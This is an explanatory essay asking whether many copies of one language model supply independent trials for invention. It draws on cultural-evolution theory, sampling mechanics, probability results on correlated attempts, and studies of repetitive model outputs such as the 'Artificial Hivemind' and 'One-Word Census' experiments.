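# Whether copies of one language model can supply independent attempts at invention

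## What an independent trial is, and what differs between copies of a model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time, using billions of numbers called weights. Its developer sets the weights by training the program on a huge body of text, and can then run the same weights on many machines at once. Each running instance is a copy, with the same weights as the others but its own instructions and its own random choices. A million copies can make a million attempts at a proof, a drug or a machine. The value of those attempts depends partly on whether they are independent trials, meaning that each one's chance of success does not depend on whether the others succeed or fail.

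### Why variety counts as well as number

The best-known formal model of the idea that inventions come from many varied attempts is from anthropology. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) models a group in which every learner tries to copy the most skilled person, for instance at weaving nets. Most learners end up worse than the person they copy, because hard skills are difficult to learn by watching. A few end up better, through luck, error or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them. Skill accumulates when the gain from having a good person to copy exceeds the loss in copying. More learners help, and so does a wider spread in the skill they reach from the same example. In Henrich's formula, this spread multiplies the benefit of numbers, so extra learners who all make the same mistakes add very little.

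Henrich's test case was Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items, while the people across the strait had nearly all of those and hundreds more. At one Tasmanian site, Rocky Cape, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every bone tool 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappeared, while the simpler stone tools improved a little. Henrich argues that the group of people learning from one another had become too small to sustain the difficult skills.

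That evidence comes from one island, and the model used to explain it assumed that every learner could observe the whole population. Baldini (2013), in *Revisiting the effect of population size on cumulative cultural evolution*, separated population size from the number of people each learner can observe. In his model, population size had little effect on the level of skill a group could maintain under a wide range of conditions. The number of people each learner could observe and the rate of copying error usually mattered more.

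*Innovation in the collective brain* (Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2016) broadens the theory, treating a society as a "collective brain" whose rate of innovation depends on how connected people are, how faithfully they copy, and how much their results vary. Extra variation mostly produces failures, since there are more ways to make something worse than better, but it still helps innovation because learners choose whom to copy and the rare improvements spread. The paper cites a comparison of 68 countries in which a wider spread of values and beliefs went with more innovation, though the correlation cannot show which caused which. It also cites theory and experiments in which too much connection reduces variety because everyone adopts the same successful example. Muthukrishna and Henrich think real societies are still far from that point.

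Writers on AI have taken up the part of the theory about numbers. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cites Henrich in *What fully automated firms will look like* to argue that firms with millions of AI workers would get far more chances at lucky mistakes, experiments and inventions. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes in *The Adolescence of Technology* a future model running as millions of copies that can each act independently on unrelated tasks. If the copies tend to try the same things, they supply less of the variety that the theory requires than the same number of independent workers would.

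In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe running millions of human-level systems as a plausible route to superintelligence, but they list as an unsolved research question how much a group of identical language models, perhaps with different prompts, can gain from being a group. There is some evidence that numbers alone are not enough. In the experiments of *TerraLingua* (2026), populations of language-model agents built up institutions and reused one another's products only when environmental pressure, limits on their cognition and shared artifacts reinforced each other, and scale, intelligence and creativity were not sufficient.

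### How a model writes

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose the next token, the program passes the context through the model's weights. The context is all the text the copy has before it: the prompt, any documents, and everything it has written so far. This gives each token in the model's vocabulary a score *z*, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(*z*). The program draws one token at random with those probabilities, adds it to the end of the context, and starts again. It stops when it draws a special token that marks the end. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) calls this procedure ancestral sampling.

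Developers usually adjust the probabilities before a token is drawn by dividing every score *z* by a temperature *T*, which makes each token's probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*). A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between likely and unlikely tokens, and a temperature above 1 narrows them. When the temperature is close to zero, the model picks the most likely token every time, so copies with the same prompt write the same text unless small numerical differences between machines change a choice.

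Top-p sampling removes unlikely tokens. It ranks the tokens, keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to more than a chosen threshold *p*, and rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. Top-k sampling, an older method, keeps a fixed number of tokens however the probability is spread. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced top-p because the two obvious alternatives produced poor text. Aiming for the most probable text gave too little diversity compared with human writing, while sampling from the full distribution gave text that was lower in quality and much less probable than human writing. The number of useful candidates at each step ranged from one to about a thousand, so a fixed cut-off like top-k's fits badly.

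To see what the two settings do, suppose a copy is designing a kite, has just written "for the frame, use", and has only three plausible tokens to choose from.

| Setting | bamboo | carbon | paper | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 1.30 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 0.86 |
| Temperature 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% | 1.50 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.85 | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0.92 |

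Entropy, in the last column, measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over the options, where *p* here is the probability of each option. It is zero when one option is certain and, for three options, reaches its maximum of 1.58 when all are equally likely. Temperature changes the entropy substantially, but bamboo stays first and paper last in every row. A higher temperature can make a copy more likely to choose an option that the weights rank low, but it cannot change the ranking. Top-p rules paper out, so no copy that reaches this point with this context will choose it.

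A copy also samples one token at a time, while an idea may take a paragraph to describe. The probability that a copy proposes a bamboo kite is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that describe one, and there are many such texts. Two copies may therefore start with different words and still propose the same kite. An early token can also commit one copy to an approach that the others never take. Only experiments can determine how often each happens.

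### Where the probabilities come from

Training sets the weights in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a large collection of mostly human writing. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training is all the training after that, including fine-tuning on examples of good answers. It also includes preference tuning, which trains the model to give answers that people prefer, or that a reward model (a second model trained to imitate their judgments) scores highly. In another kind, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts problems, for example in mathematics or programming, and a program checks each answer. Training then makes the kinds of output that led to correct answers more probable.

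The weights are normally fixed from then on. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year the later stages of training have begun to use as much computing power as pretraining, or more. Amodei writes that pretraining leaves a model with a vast range of humanlike personas, and that researchers believe post-training selects one or more of them. If so, the copies people use may start from a narrower range than the base model did. Amodei offers this as a belief about training in general, so it does not by itself establish how much variety a given model loses.

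For problems with checkable answers, pass@*k* directly measures the value of repeated attempts. It is the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct, so pass@1 measures the reliability of a single attempt and pass@1,000 measures the chance that a thousand attempts include a correct answer. The blog Cold Takes describes a similar use of copying by hypothetical digital people, who are simulated persons and not language models. They could copy themselves hundreds of times, try different approaches to a problem, and keep only the most successful version. Both this plan and pass@*k* require a way to tell which attempts succeeded.

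### What copies share and what they do not

Two copies of a model can differ in their random draws, their prompts, the personas those prompts assign (such as "answer as a marine engineer"), the documents they have been given, and the history of their own work. All of these except the random draws are text in the context. This text can change the probabilities a great deal, since the next token depends on the entire context, but every copy processes it with the same weights. A copy told to answer as a marine engineer and a copy told to answer as a beekeeper therefore use the same knowledge and the same preferences about what a good answer looks like, both learned in training.

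Amodei also mentions groups of copies that a developer fine-tunes for particular tasks. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so these groups are closely related but different models, and evidence about exact copies may not apply to them. Genewein and colleagues observe that specialization in present-day collectives is often superficial, coming from prompts given to one generalist model or from roles that the agents work out among themselves. The gains from these collectives often come from doing many things at once.

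Differences in context can also disappear. A developer can duplicate a copy's memory along with its weights, so that a thousand copies start with the same history as well as the same training. They then differ only as each does its own work, and sharing that work makes them more alike again. Patel expects AI firms to pass every insight from every copy to all the others, and considers this a great advantage over human firms. It may well be an advantage for spreading a good idea once one has been found. By Muthukrishna and Henrich's reasoning, it also has a drawback, because copies that have all read the same findings lose one of the few differences between them.

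### Three meanings of "independent"

People use the word "independent" for at least three different properties, and copies of a model can have one without the others. The example of a weighted die helps to distinguish them.

When copies of a model have the same weights and the same prompt, their outputs are statistically independent almost by construction, provided that no copy reads what another has written. The outputs are like repeated throws of one weighted die, where no throw influences another and someone who knows exactly how the die is weighted learns nothing about the next throw from the last. This is what people mean when they say that samples from a model are independent.

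*Independence of the successes.* Now suppose that only a six wins, and that the thrower drew the die at random from a bag of two. One die shows a six on half of its throws and the other never does, but the thrower does not know which one was drawn. The chance of a six on the first throw is one in four. If a six comes up, the die must be the one that can show sixes, so the chance on the next throw rises to one in two. If the first ten throws produce no six, the chance that the thrower has that die falls to about one in a thousand.

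A laboratory that puts a model to work on an unsolved problem is in much the same position, because it does not know whether the model can solve it. Each failure should therefore lower the laboratory's estimate of the chance that the copies still running will succeed. The draws are independent given the weights, but the successes are correlated for anyone who does not know what the weights can do. This correlation can greatly reduce the chance of at least one success. Ten throws of the one die give a chance of just under 50% of at least one six. If ten people each pick a die from their own bag and throw it once, the chance is about 94%, although the average chance of a six per throw is the same in both cases.

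*Difference between the results.* Suppose a third die shows a four on 95 throws in a hundred and each other face on one, and each face stands for an idea. Ten throws produce about one and a half different ideas on average, while a fair die would produce about five. The throws are independent, and the thrower may know the weighting perfectly, but the die nearly always lands on the same idea.

Variety among results is also different from independence of successes. A thousand copies may return a thousand different wrong answers because the model lacks one necessary fact. They may also all return the same answer to a sum because it is right, in which case more variety is undesirable. Henrich's model specifically requires variation in how well the results work, which ten kites in ten colours do not supply if they all fly equally badly.

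Human inventors seem more independent than copies of a model because each has a separate education, memory and set of interests, which affect what a person can make of an accident. Charles Goodyear had learned what was wrong with rubber through his contact with the Roxbury India Rubber Company, so when some accidentally touched a hot stove, he could see the use of what he had found. A copy of a model can read about the rubber trade's problems, but every other copy would interpret the same pages with the same weights. Still, people are not fully independent, because they share schools, languages and books. Muthukrishna and Henrich say this shared culture is why several inventors sometimes make the same discovery at about the same time. To stand in for separate inventors, copies of a model therefore need only be about as varied, and about as unlikely to fail together, as people who grew up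 on many of the same books.

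## What probability theory says about repeated draws from one model

How much a million copies lose by sharing one set of weights depends on how people use the answers. People may average the answers, take a vote, test each one and keep the best, or collect all the different ideas. Each use has its own formula for the loss, and copies that add almost nothing to an average can still be valuable in a search.

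### Shared and separate chances

Some problems need only one right answer, which a reliable test will recognize. If ten people work on such a problem separately, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 65%. For *n* people who each have a chance *p* of success, it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose ten copies of one model replace the people, and the model can solve one problem in five. Each copy succeeds half the time on those problems and never on the rest. A single copy's average chance of success is still 10%, but ten copies together solve only about 20% of the problems. At least one copy nearly always succeeds on a problem the model can solve, so even a million copies would solve only 20%.

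Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that copies sharing the same chance of success on each problem are at least as likely to all fail as independent solvers with the same average chance. Let θ be the copies' shared chance on a given problem, and *s* the average of θ over all the problems. The probability that *n* copies all fail is the average of (1 − θ)ⁿ. This function is convex in θ, meaning that its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. By Jensen's inequality, its average is therefore at least (1 − *s*)ⁿ, which is the probability that *n* independent solvers with chance *s* all fail. For two or more copies, the two probabilities are equal only if θ is the same for every problem, and the gap between them grows as θ becomes more spread out.

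Few sets of problems divide so neatly into possible and impossible. Bay and Yearick also work out the case in which θ follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The failure rate then falls as a power of *n* instead of exponentially. With the same average and variance as in the invented example, their formula gives a success rate of 28% for ten copies, 59% for a thousand and 83% for a million. Halving the failure rate takes about 256 times as many copies, whereas with separate solvers, seven more would be enough. Extra copies keep helping, very slowly, until they have solved every problem the model has any chance of solving.

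Differences between solvers' chances of success can also help a group. Suppose that two people in the group of ten have a 50% chance and the other eight have none. The average is still 10%, but the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.5², or 75%, compared with 65% for ten equal solvers. The chance that a group of separate solvers fails is the product of its members' chances of failing. By the arithmetic-geometric mean inequality, a product of numbers with a fixed average is largest when the numbers are equal, so for a given average, the group is most likely to fail when all its members have the same chance.

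The three results, 20%, 65% and 75%, all assume that each member of the group has a one-in-five chance of being a solver who succeeds half the time. The group's chance of success is 20% if either all members are such solvers or none are, 65% if each member's status is determined independently, and 75% if exactly two members are certain to be such solvers. Specialists can therefore raise a group's chances without being any better on average, if they are good at different problems. Prompts or documents could do the same for copies if they raised some copies' chances on a problem while lowering others'.

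*The Montparnasse Algorithm for RNA Design* (2026) describes a program that runs 100 workers on the same puzzle, which is to find an RNA molecule with a given structure. If one search has a 20% chance of success in a day, ten independent searches have an 89% chance of at least one success. The paper reports that this calculation is a good guide for easy puzzles. On hard ones, the searches arrive at the same partial designs and get stuck on the same faults, so extra workers mostly repeat work. The program therefore makes the workers share a pool of partial designs, and uses the rule for admitting designs to keep the workers from converging.

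### Averages and votes

Someone planning a machine may ask many copies what it will cost and average their estimates. Let each estimate have a random error with variance σ², and let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two estimates, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The sum of *n* errors contains *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *r*σ². The variance of the average is therefore σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, which is what this number of independent estimates would give:

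*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

This is the effective number for averages. It comes from survey statistics, where it corrects for the similar answers that members of one household tend to give, and Bay and Yearick trace it to a 1965 textbook by Leslie Kish. As *n* grows, the effective number rises toward a ceiling of 1/*r*. With *r* = 0.7, the ceiling is 1.43, and forty estimates count as 40/28.3, or 1.4, independent estimates. The formula also works for different models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), it closely predicted the effective number of votes from a panel of nine judge models, which was about two.

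Averaging does not remove a bias that all the copies share. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, asked models for rough estimates of quantities in physics, geography and demographics. About 87% of the squared error was bias common to a model's answers to the same question, and averaging reduced the error by only about 6%. A single copy came within a factor of ten of the reference answer on 31.6% of the questions, and the average of thirty copies did so on 33.4%. At least one of the thirty copies came that close on 57.3%, but averaging does not identify which one. Some of the reference answers were implausible, so the exact size of the bias is uncertain.

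Copies that read the same document share any errors in it. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) separates these from the errors that agents make while extracting information. It derives a limit on how many independent agents a group is worth, which is lower when the group's extraction errors are correlated because its members use the same base model. If the two kinds of error are equally large, the formula says that an unlimited number of agents would be worth two independent agents when their extraction errors are unrelated, and one and a third when those errors have a correlation of 0.5.

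For answers that are either right or wrong, Fortuna and Bertalanič show that *r* measures how much the problems differ in difficulty. It is the variance of θ divided by *s*(1 − *s*). In the invented example, *r* is 0.04/0.09, or 0.44, so an average over ten copies is only as precise as an average over two independent attempts.

Bay and Yearick checked this on five runs of a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which attempted each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times per run. A problem's success rate hardly changed from run to run, and they estimated the correlation between attempts at the same problem at about 0.0007. Nearly all the correlation in the full set of attempts came from differences in difficulty between problems.

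Bay and Yearick call the limit 1/*r* the correlation ceiling, and they apply it only to estimating a model's average score on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems). In published logs with 10,000 attempts per problem, *r* lay between 0.41 and 0.61, so those attempts measured the average score about as precisely as two independent attempts per problem would. Adding problems would therefore improve the measurement more than adding attempts. They state explicitly that the ceiling does not limit the chance that at least one attempt is right.

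As more copies vote, the winner settles on the answer the model gives most often, so the vote ends up right only on problems where that answer is right. Bay and Yearick call the share of such problems the modal ceiling. In the 256-attempt runs, the modal ceiling was 45%, although at least one attempt was right on 88% of the problems. The right answer can win without a majority, for example with 20% of the draws when no wrong answer gets more than 10%. If one wrong answer gets 30%, the right answer loses, and adding copies makes that result more certain.

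Fortuna and Bertalanič saw the same gap in 13 models with 3 to 20 billion weights each. On a set of school mathematics problems, a single copy was right on 34.3%, a vote of five copies on 34.1%, and at least one of thirty copies on 54.4%. Their prompts asked for the answer before any explanation, so most of the models had no chance to reason first, which probably lowered the accuracy of a single copy.

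The effective number is again useful when there are only two possible answers. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) approximates a vote among correlated agents by a vote among the effective number of independent ones. By this approximation, forty voters who are each right 60% of the time choose correctly about 90% of the time if they are independent, but only about 60% of the time, like a single voter, if *r* = 0.7.

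*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) derives the accuracy of an infinitely large committee. If each member is wrong 20% of the time, the committee's error rate cannot fall below about 4% at the weaker correlations found between different families of models, or below about 18% at the stronger ones.

### Keeping the best attempt

*Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024) describes the search for a new product as a broad exploration in which people keep the most valuable ideas and discard the rest, so that success depends on the best idea in the pool. Correlation between draws affects this kind of search differently than it affects an average or a vote, because inventors do not usually average their designs or vote on them.

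Suppose each attempt's score comes from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of any two copies have correlation *r*. *Maximum of sparsely equicorrelated Gaussian fields and applications* (2026) uses the standard split of each score into √*r* times a part that all copies share plus √(1 − *r*) times a part unique to that copy. The shared part raises or lowers every score equally, so it doesn't affect which copy is best, and its average is zero. The expected best score of *n* copies is therefore √(1 − *r*) times that of *n* independent attempts. Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed how to calculate averages of this kind for any correlation from those for independent scores.

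For large *n*, the expected best of *n* independent normal scores is roughly √(2 ln *n*). Multiplying by √(1 − *r*) gives √(2(1 − *r*) ln *n*), which is the expected best of *n*^(1 − *r*) independent attempts. By this rule, 10,000 copies with *r* = 0.5 have the same expected best as 100 independent attempts. The rule is rough because √(2 ln *n*) is not very accurate even for large *n*. A more exact expected best for 10,000 independent scores is 3.85. That makes the copies' expected best 2.72, the same as for about 190 independent attempts. The approximation in the CBU statistics Wiki's *Quick formula for the expected value of a Normal order statistic* gives 196.

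The following values, calculated for *r* = 0.5, show how differently the same copies count in an average and in a search.

| Copies | Worth in an average | Expected best score | Worth in a search (rule) | Worth in a search (expected maxima) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.98 | 1.77 | 10 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 2.72 | 100 | 190 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 3.44 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

In a search, a million copies are equivalent to only about 2,000 independent inventors, but adding more copies raises that number without a fixed limit. An average or a vote uses every attempt, so an error shared by all the copies stays in the result no matter how many there are. A search tests each attempt separately, so a rare good one can pass even if nearly all the copies make the same mistake.

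Suppose each draw has a 1% chance of producing a working design and otherwise produces the same faulty one. A vote among many copies will choose the faulty design. But if a reliable test can identify the working design, 459 draws give a 99% chance of finding it. The limit on what averages or votes can achieve would therefore greatly underestimate what the copies can do when such a test exists.

The value of repeated draws depends on the test used to pick out the right answers. Bay and Yearick point out that a perfect, general test is rare. Programmers can run code against a set of tests and mathematicians can submit a proof to a proof checker, but many tests measure a stand-in for success that a wrong answer can also satisfy. If one draw in 10,000 is right, and a test passes every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones, a million draws yield about 10,100 answers that pass, of which about 100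 are right.

Using copies also carries a risk that the expected best score does not show. With *r* = 0.5, the shared part of the score has a standard deviation of 0.71. About one time in six, it lowers every copy's score by at least 0.71, and adding copies does not reduce that loss. Independent inventors have no shared part, so they are much less likely to all score low at once.

The rule *n*^(1 − *r*) also holds only for bell-curve scores. *Search Contests* (2026) credits Dahan and Mendelson (2001) with showing that the best number of parallel tests depends on how likely very large payoffs are (the tail of their distribution). Henrich's model of skill has a longer tail than the bell curve, and correlation does less harm there.

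### Correlated learners in Henrich's formula

Henrich's model is also about the best of many attempts, because every learner copies the most skilled person in the group. Each learner's result follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. The peak of the curve lies below the skill of the person they copy by an amount α, which is larger for skills that are harder to copy. A second number, β, measures how widely the results vary. From one generation to the next, the average skill changes by

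−α + β(ε + ln *N*)

where *N* is the number of learners and ε is a constant of about 0.577. In Henrich's derivation, the most skilled of *N* people is on average β ln *N* above the group's mean. The next generation copies that person and falls short by α − βε on average.

Because *N* enters only through its logarithm, doubling the number of learners adds just 0.69β, while doubling β doubles the whole term β(ε + ln *N*). Skill improves only if *N* exceeds e^(α/β − ε), which is about 1,670 learners when α is eight times β. Henrich estimates that Tasmania had about 800 learners of a typical skill. He starts from a population of 4,000, leaves out children and older people who were unlikely to take up new practices, and allows for a division of work between men and women. A skill with this ratio of α to β would decline with 800 learners and improve with 4,000.

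The formula assumes that each learner's result varies independently of the others'. *Chapter 13 Demography* simulates the model and implements this assumption in a single step. Each round, the program finds the highest skill in the group and then draws a new value for each individual. Henrich considers learners who "make the same kinds of mistakes" and represents them by a small β. A small β means that the learners' results are all close together, but the model has no separate term for luck that affects the whole group.

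Adding such luck to Henrich's formula takes one further step, which is not in his paper. Split each learner's result into a part that all share and a part of the learner's own, with correlation *r* between learners, and let the separate parts still follow a Gumbel distribution. Their spread is then β√(1 − *r*), and the average change in skill becomes

−α + β(ε + √(1 − *r*) ln *N*)

On these assumptions, *N* correlated learners are equivalent to *N*^√(1 − *r*) independent ones. With *r* = 0.5, a million copies would be equivalent to about 17,500 independent learners, compared with about 2,000 attempts under the bell curve. With *r* = 0.9, they would be equivalent to about 79. The threshold for the skill in the example would rise from 1,670 learners to about 36,000 at *r* = 0.5 and about 16 billion at *r* = 0.9. If copies also vary less overall than people do, β is smaller and the threshold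 rises further.

### Counting different ideas

Some projects need many different ideas, such as a long list of materials to test. If one draw produces idea *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, the chance that *n* draws include it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ. The expected number of different ideas in *n* draws is the sum of these chances over all ideas.

To see how much the distribution matters, imagine two models that can each propose 1,000 ideas. The first proposes all of them equally often. The second proposes each of ten of its ideas 9% of the time, and the other 990 share the remaining 10% equally.

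| Draws | Different ideas, even model | Different ideas, top-heavy model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 105 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 640 |

The top-heavy model needs about 10,000 draws to produce as many different ideas as the even one produces in 1,000. A common measure of this concentration is the effective number of ideas, 1/Σ*p*ᵢ², where Σ*p*ᵢ² is the chance that two draws give the same idea. It is 1,000 for the even model and about 12 for the top-heavy one. Bay and Yearick apply this measure to the final answers in their 256-attempt runs and report a median of about 13 per problem. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* instead uses 2 raised to the power of the entropy, which gives rare ideas more weight and comes to about 22 for the top-heavy model. A model can produce more different ideas than either measure indicates, and the top-heavy one produces 640 in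 10,000 draws.

The number of independent attempts in a single set depends heavily on the definition used. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026) examines automated searches for investment strategies. The best of many trials can look good by luck, so the standard for accepting it should rise with the number of trials. In its searches, about 100 trials contained 22 to 44 distinct hypotheses. They counted as 10 to 32 independent trials by Kish's formula, but only 6 to 8 by a measure of how many separate patterns the strategies' returns contained.

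Because exp(*z*) is always greater than zero, full sampling gives some probability to every text that a copy has room to write, including a description of any invention that the model's vocabulary can express. *Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes top-k and top-p as sampling from a truncated distribution. With either method, a copy cannot produce an idea if every wording of it requires at least one token that the truncation removes.

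Ideas that remain possible may still be extremely rare. Suppose an idea depends on nine unusual choices in a row, and a copy makes each one time in ten. The idea turns up on average once in a billion draws. A million copies with one draw each would have a 0.1% chance of finding it, and it would take about 690 million draws to have an even chance. If a thousand equally likely sequences of choices all led to the idea, its probability would rise to one in a million, and a million copies would have a 63% chance of finding it.

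Sampling settings can change these odds greatly. If each of the nine choices is between two options, a temperature of 2 raises the probability of the rarer option from 10% to 25%, and that of the whole sequence to one in 262,144. The higher temperature also makes every other unlikely choice more common, including the bad ones. Top-p with a threshold of 0.85 would remove the rarer option at every step, so no copy could reach the idea by that sequence.

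## Experiments that repeat one open-ended prompt

How well many copies of a model can search depends on how their answers are spread across different ideas. The simplest way to measure this is to send a model the same prompt many times and compare the answers. Each copy sees only the prompt, not the other answers, so the answers differ only because of random sampling. Researchers choose open-ended prompts, which have many acceptable answers.

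It is difficult to decide whether two answers contain the same idea, because their wording nearly always differs. One method uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector (a long list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The embedding similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Fifty answers make 1,225 pairs, and the average similarity over those pairs measures how alike the answers are overall. Another method is to have a person or another model label the main idea of each answer and then count the labels. A prompt that permits only one-word answers avoids the problem, because a program can check whether two words match.

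### Artificial Hivemind

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, ran this experiment on requests that people had sent to a chatbot. They took 37,426 short English requests from WildChat, a public collection, and used a model to pick out 26,070 that allow many valid answers. They chose 100 of these, including requests for a metaphor involving time and a motto for a social media page about success and wealth. They asked 86 people to check whether such queries are open-ended, with three people rating each one. At least two of the three said yes for 89% of the queries. About a third of the ratings put the number of reasonable answers above 20, but almost a fifth put it below three, so some repetition was to be expected.

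The experiment covered more than 70 models, of which the paper reports 25 in detail. Each model answered each query 50 times, at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. The average similarity among a model's 50 answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, and 0.9 in about 44%. Answers paired at random from the whole collection, mostly to different queries, had similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2.

Different models also gave similar answers. For any two of the 25 models, the average similarity between their answers to the same query was between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen model wrote exactly the same motto for the social media page, and models from two different companies both began a product description with "Elevate your iPhone with our".

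Queries with more possible answers produced only slightly more varied responses. Across 42 models, the average similarity between responses was 0.800 for queries that at least one rater thought had more than 20 reasonable answers, and 0.837 for the rest. Jiang and colleagues also had a model rephrase 30 of the queries. The average similarity was 0.821 for responses to the same wording and 0.781 for responses to different wordings of the same query.

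### What a similarity of 0.8 means

These numbers are higher than the 0.1 to 0.2 for unrelated queries partly because answers to the same prompt share a subject. Two metaphors about time resemble each other more than a metaphor resembles a product description, whoever writes them. Jiang and colleagues now describe the unrelated pairs as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked for a fairer comparison in the original answers from 43 of the models, which Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. They measured the similarity between answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They found such pairs by using a clustering program on 50 prompts and by having a language model label the idea in each of 100 answers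 on 15 prompts. The median similarity was 0.72 for the pairs found by clustering and 0.70 for those found by labeling.

| Pairs of answers to the same prompt | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, by labels | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, by clusters | 61% | 32% |
| All pairs, as Jiang and colleagues report them | 81% | 61% |

Much of the similarity, though not all, therefore comes from answering the same prompt, in the same language and at a similar length. Jiang and colleagues' pairs still exceed a similarity of 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. That ratio is approximate, because the last row comes from a run with a different sampling method, min-p, although the ordinary settings gave figures at least as high. Jiang and colleagues also describe the 61% as a share of pairs, while their chart appears to show averages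 over all the answers to a query.

Schaeffer and colleagues also reproduced the main measurement. They asked 15 mostly newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about 12 topics, 50 times each. Metaphors from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, ranging from 0.741 for food to 0.854 for time. Newer models have not become noticeably more varied by this measure.

Similarity is a weak indicator of whether two answers share an idea. In Schaeffer and colleagues' labelled answers, similarity was higher for a pair that shared an idea than for a pair that didn't in about 73% of comparisons, where chance would give 50% and a perfect measure 100%. A fixed threshold also means different things for different prompts, because the typical similarity of answers with different ideas ranged from 0.26 on one prompt to 0.90 on another. An average near 0.8 could come from a model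 that rephrases one idea every time or from one that mixes a dominant idea with several rarer ones.

Embeddings also reflect style. In a pilot for a different experiment, Tapan Parikh found that an embedding measure ranked one model, Ernie 4.5, as the clearest outlier in content. When he read its answers, he saw that they stood out because they were wordy and formatted differently. When it had to reply in one word, its answers were quite ordinary.

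Copies of a model share habits of phrasing, which might raise the similarity scores between their answers. Schaeffer and colleagues found no sign of this in answers to unrelated prompts, where the median similarity was 0.111 within a model and 0.109 between models, but they could not rule it out for answers on the same topic.

A human baseline would help most, but none exists for these prompts. Jiang and colleagues collected people's ratings of the models' answers but no answers written by people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online for three prompts, but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them. They point out that people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. A model that often makes this comparison may have lost variety in training, or it may be reproducing what people usually write.

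### One dominant metaphor

The best-known picture in *Artificial Hivemind* shows 1,250 metaphors about time from 25 models as points on a plane. They form two groups, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver. The picture reduces the vector representing each metaphor to two numbers. In the original answers that Schaeffer and colleagues examined, those two numbers capture less than a fifth of the variation, so points that look close together may be far apart in the full vectors.

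Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model that was not among those tested, record what each answer compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 new answers and in 90.2% of 2,150 of the original ones. The weaver appeared in only 13.6% of the new answers and, counting related images such as tapestries, in 3.3% of the original ones. The remaining answers used many different metaphors, none of them common.

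Some of that tail came from answers that listed several metaphors for the user to choose from. Of the 37 different metaphors in the new answers, 26 appeared only in such lists. Among the 617 answers that committed to one metaphor, 85.1% used the river, 5.2% a thief, 3.9% a weaver and 3.6% a sculptor. The effective number of metaphors in those 617 answers was 1.86 when calculated from the entropy, and about 1.4 when calculated from the chance that two answers match.

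These figures depend on how finely the reader divides the ideas. The new answers that used the river made 49 different points about time, so counting points would show more variety. The answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics. In samples of 100 answers per topic, the effective number of ideas was 1.6 for time and 4.9 for nature.

### The One-Word Census

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids embeddings by asking models for single words. Parikh first published the census in July 2026 with 44 models and 31 prompts, and by October had extended it to 105 models and 96 prompts. Nearly all the prompts have the same form, for example "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." One just asks for a word. Each model answers each prompt eight times, with a requested temperature of 1.0 and no other instructions.

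Across all the models, 95% of the trees named were oaks and 95% of the tools were hammers. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the answers, and in the median category the top answer made up 58%. When the models could choose any word, 46% of their answers were "serendipity". The one-word limit does not seem to cause this repetition, since oak was just as dominant when Parikh removed the limit and took the first tree that each reply named.

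Parikh measures a model's conformity by the average surprisal of its answers. An answer's surprisal is −log₂ of its share of all the other models' answers, so "oak" scores 0.07 bits if 95% of those answers are "oak", while an answer with a 1% share scores 6.6 bits. He adds one to every count to keep the score finite for answers that no other model gave. The averages ran from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5, the most conformist model, to 5.30 bits for Microsoft's Phi-4.

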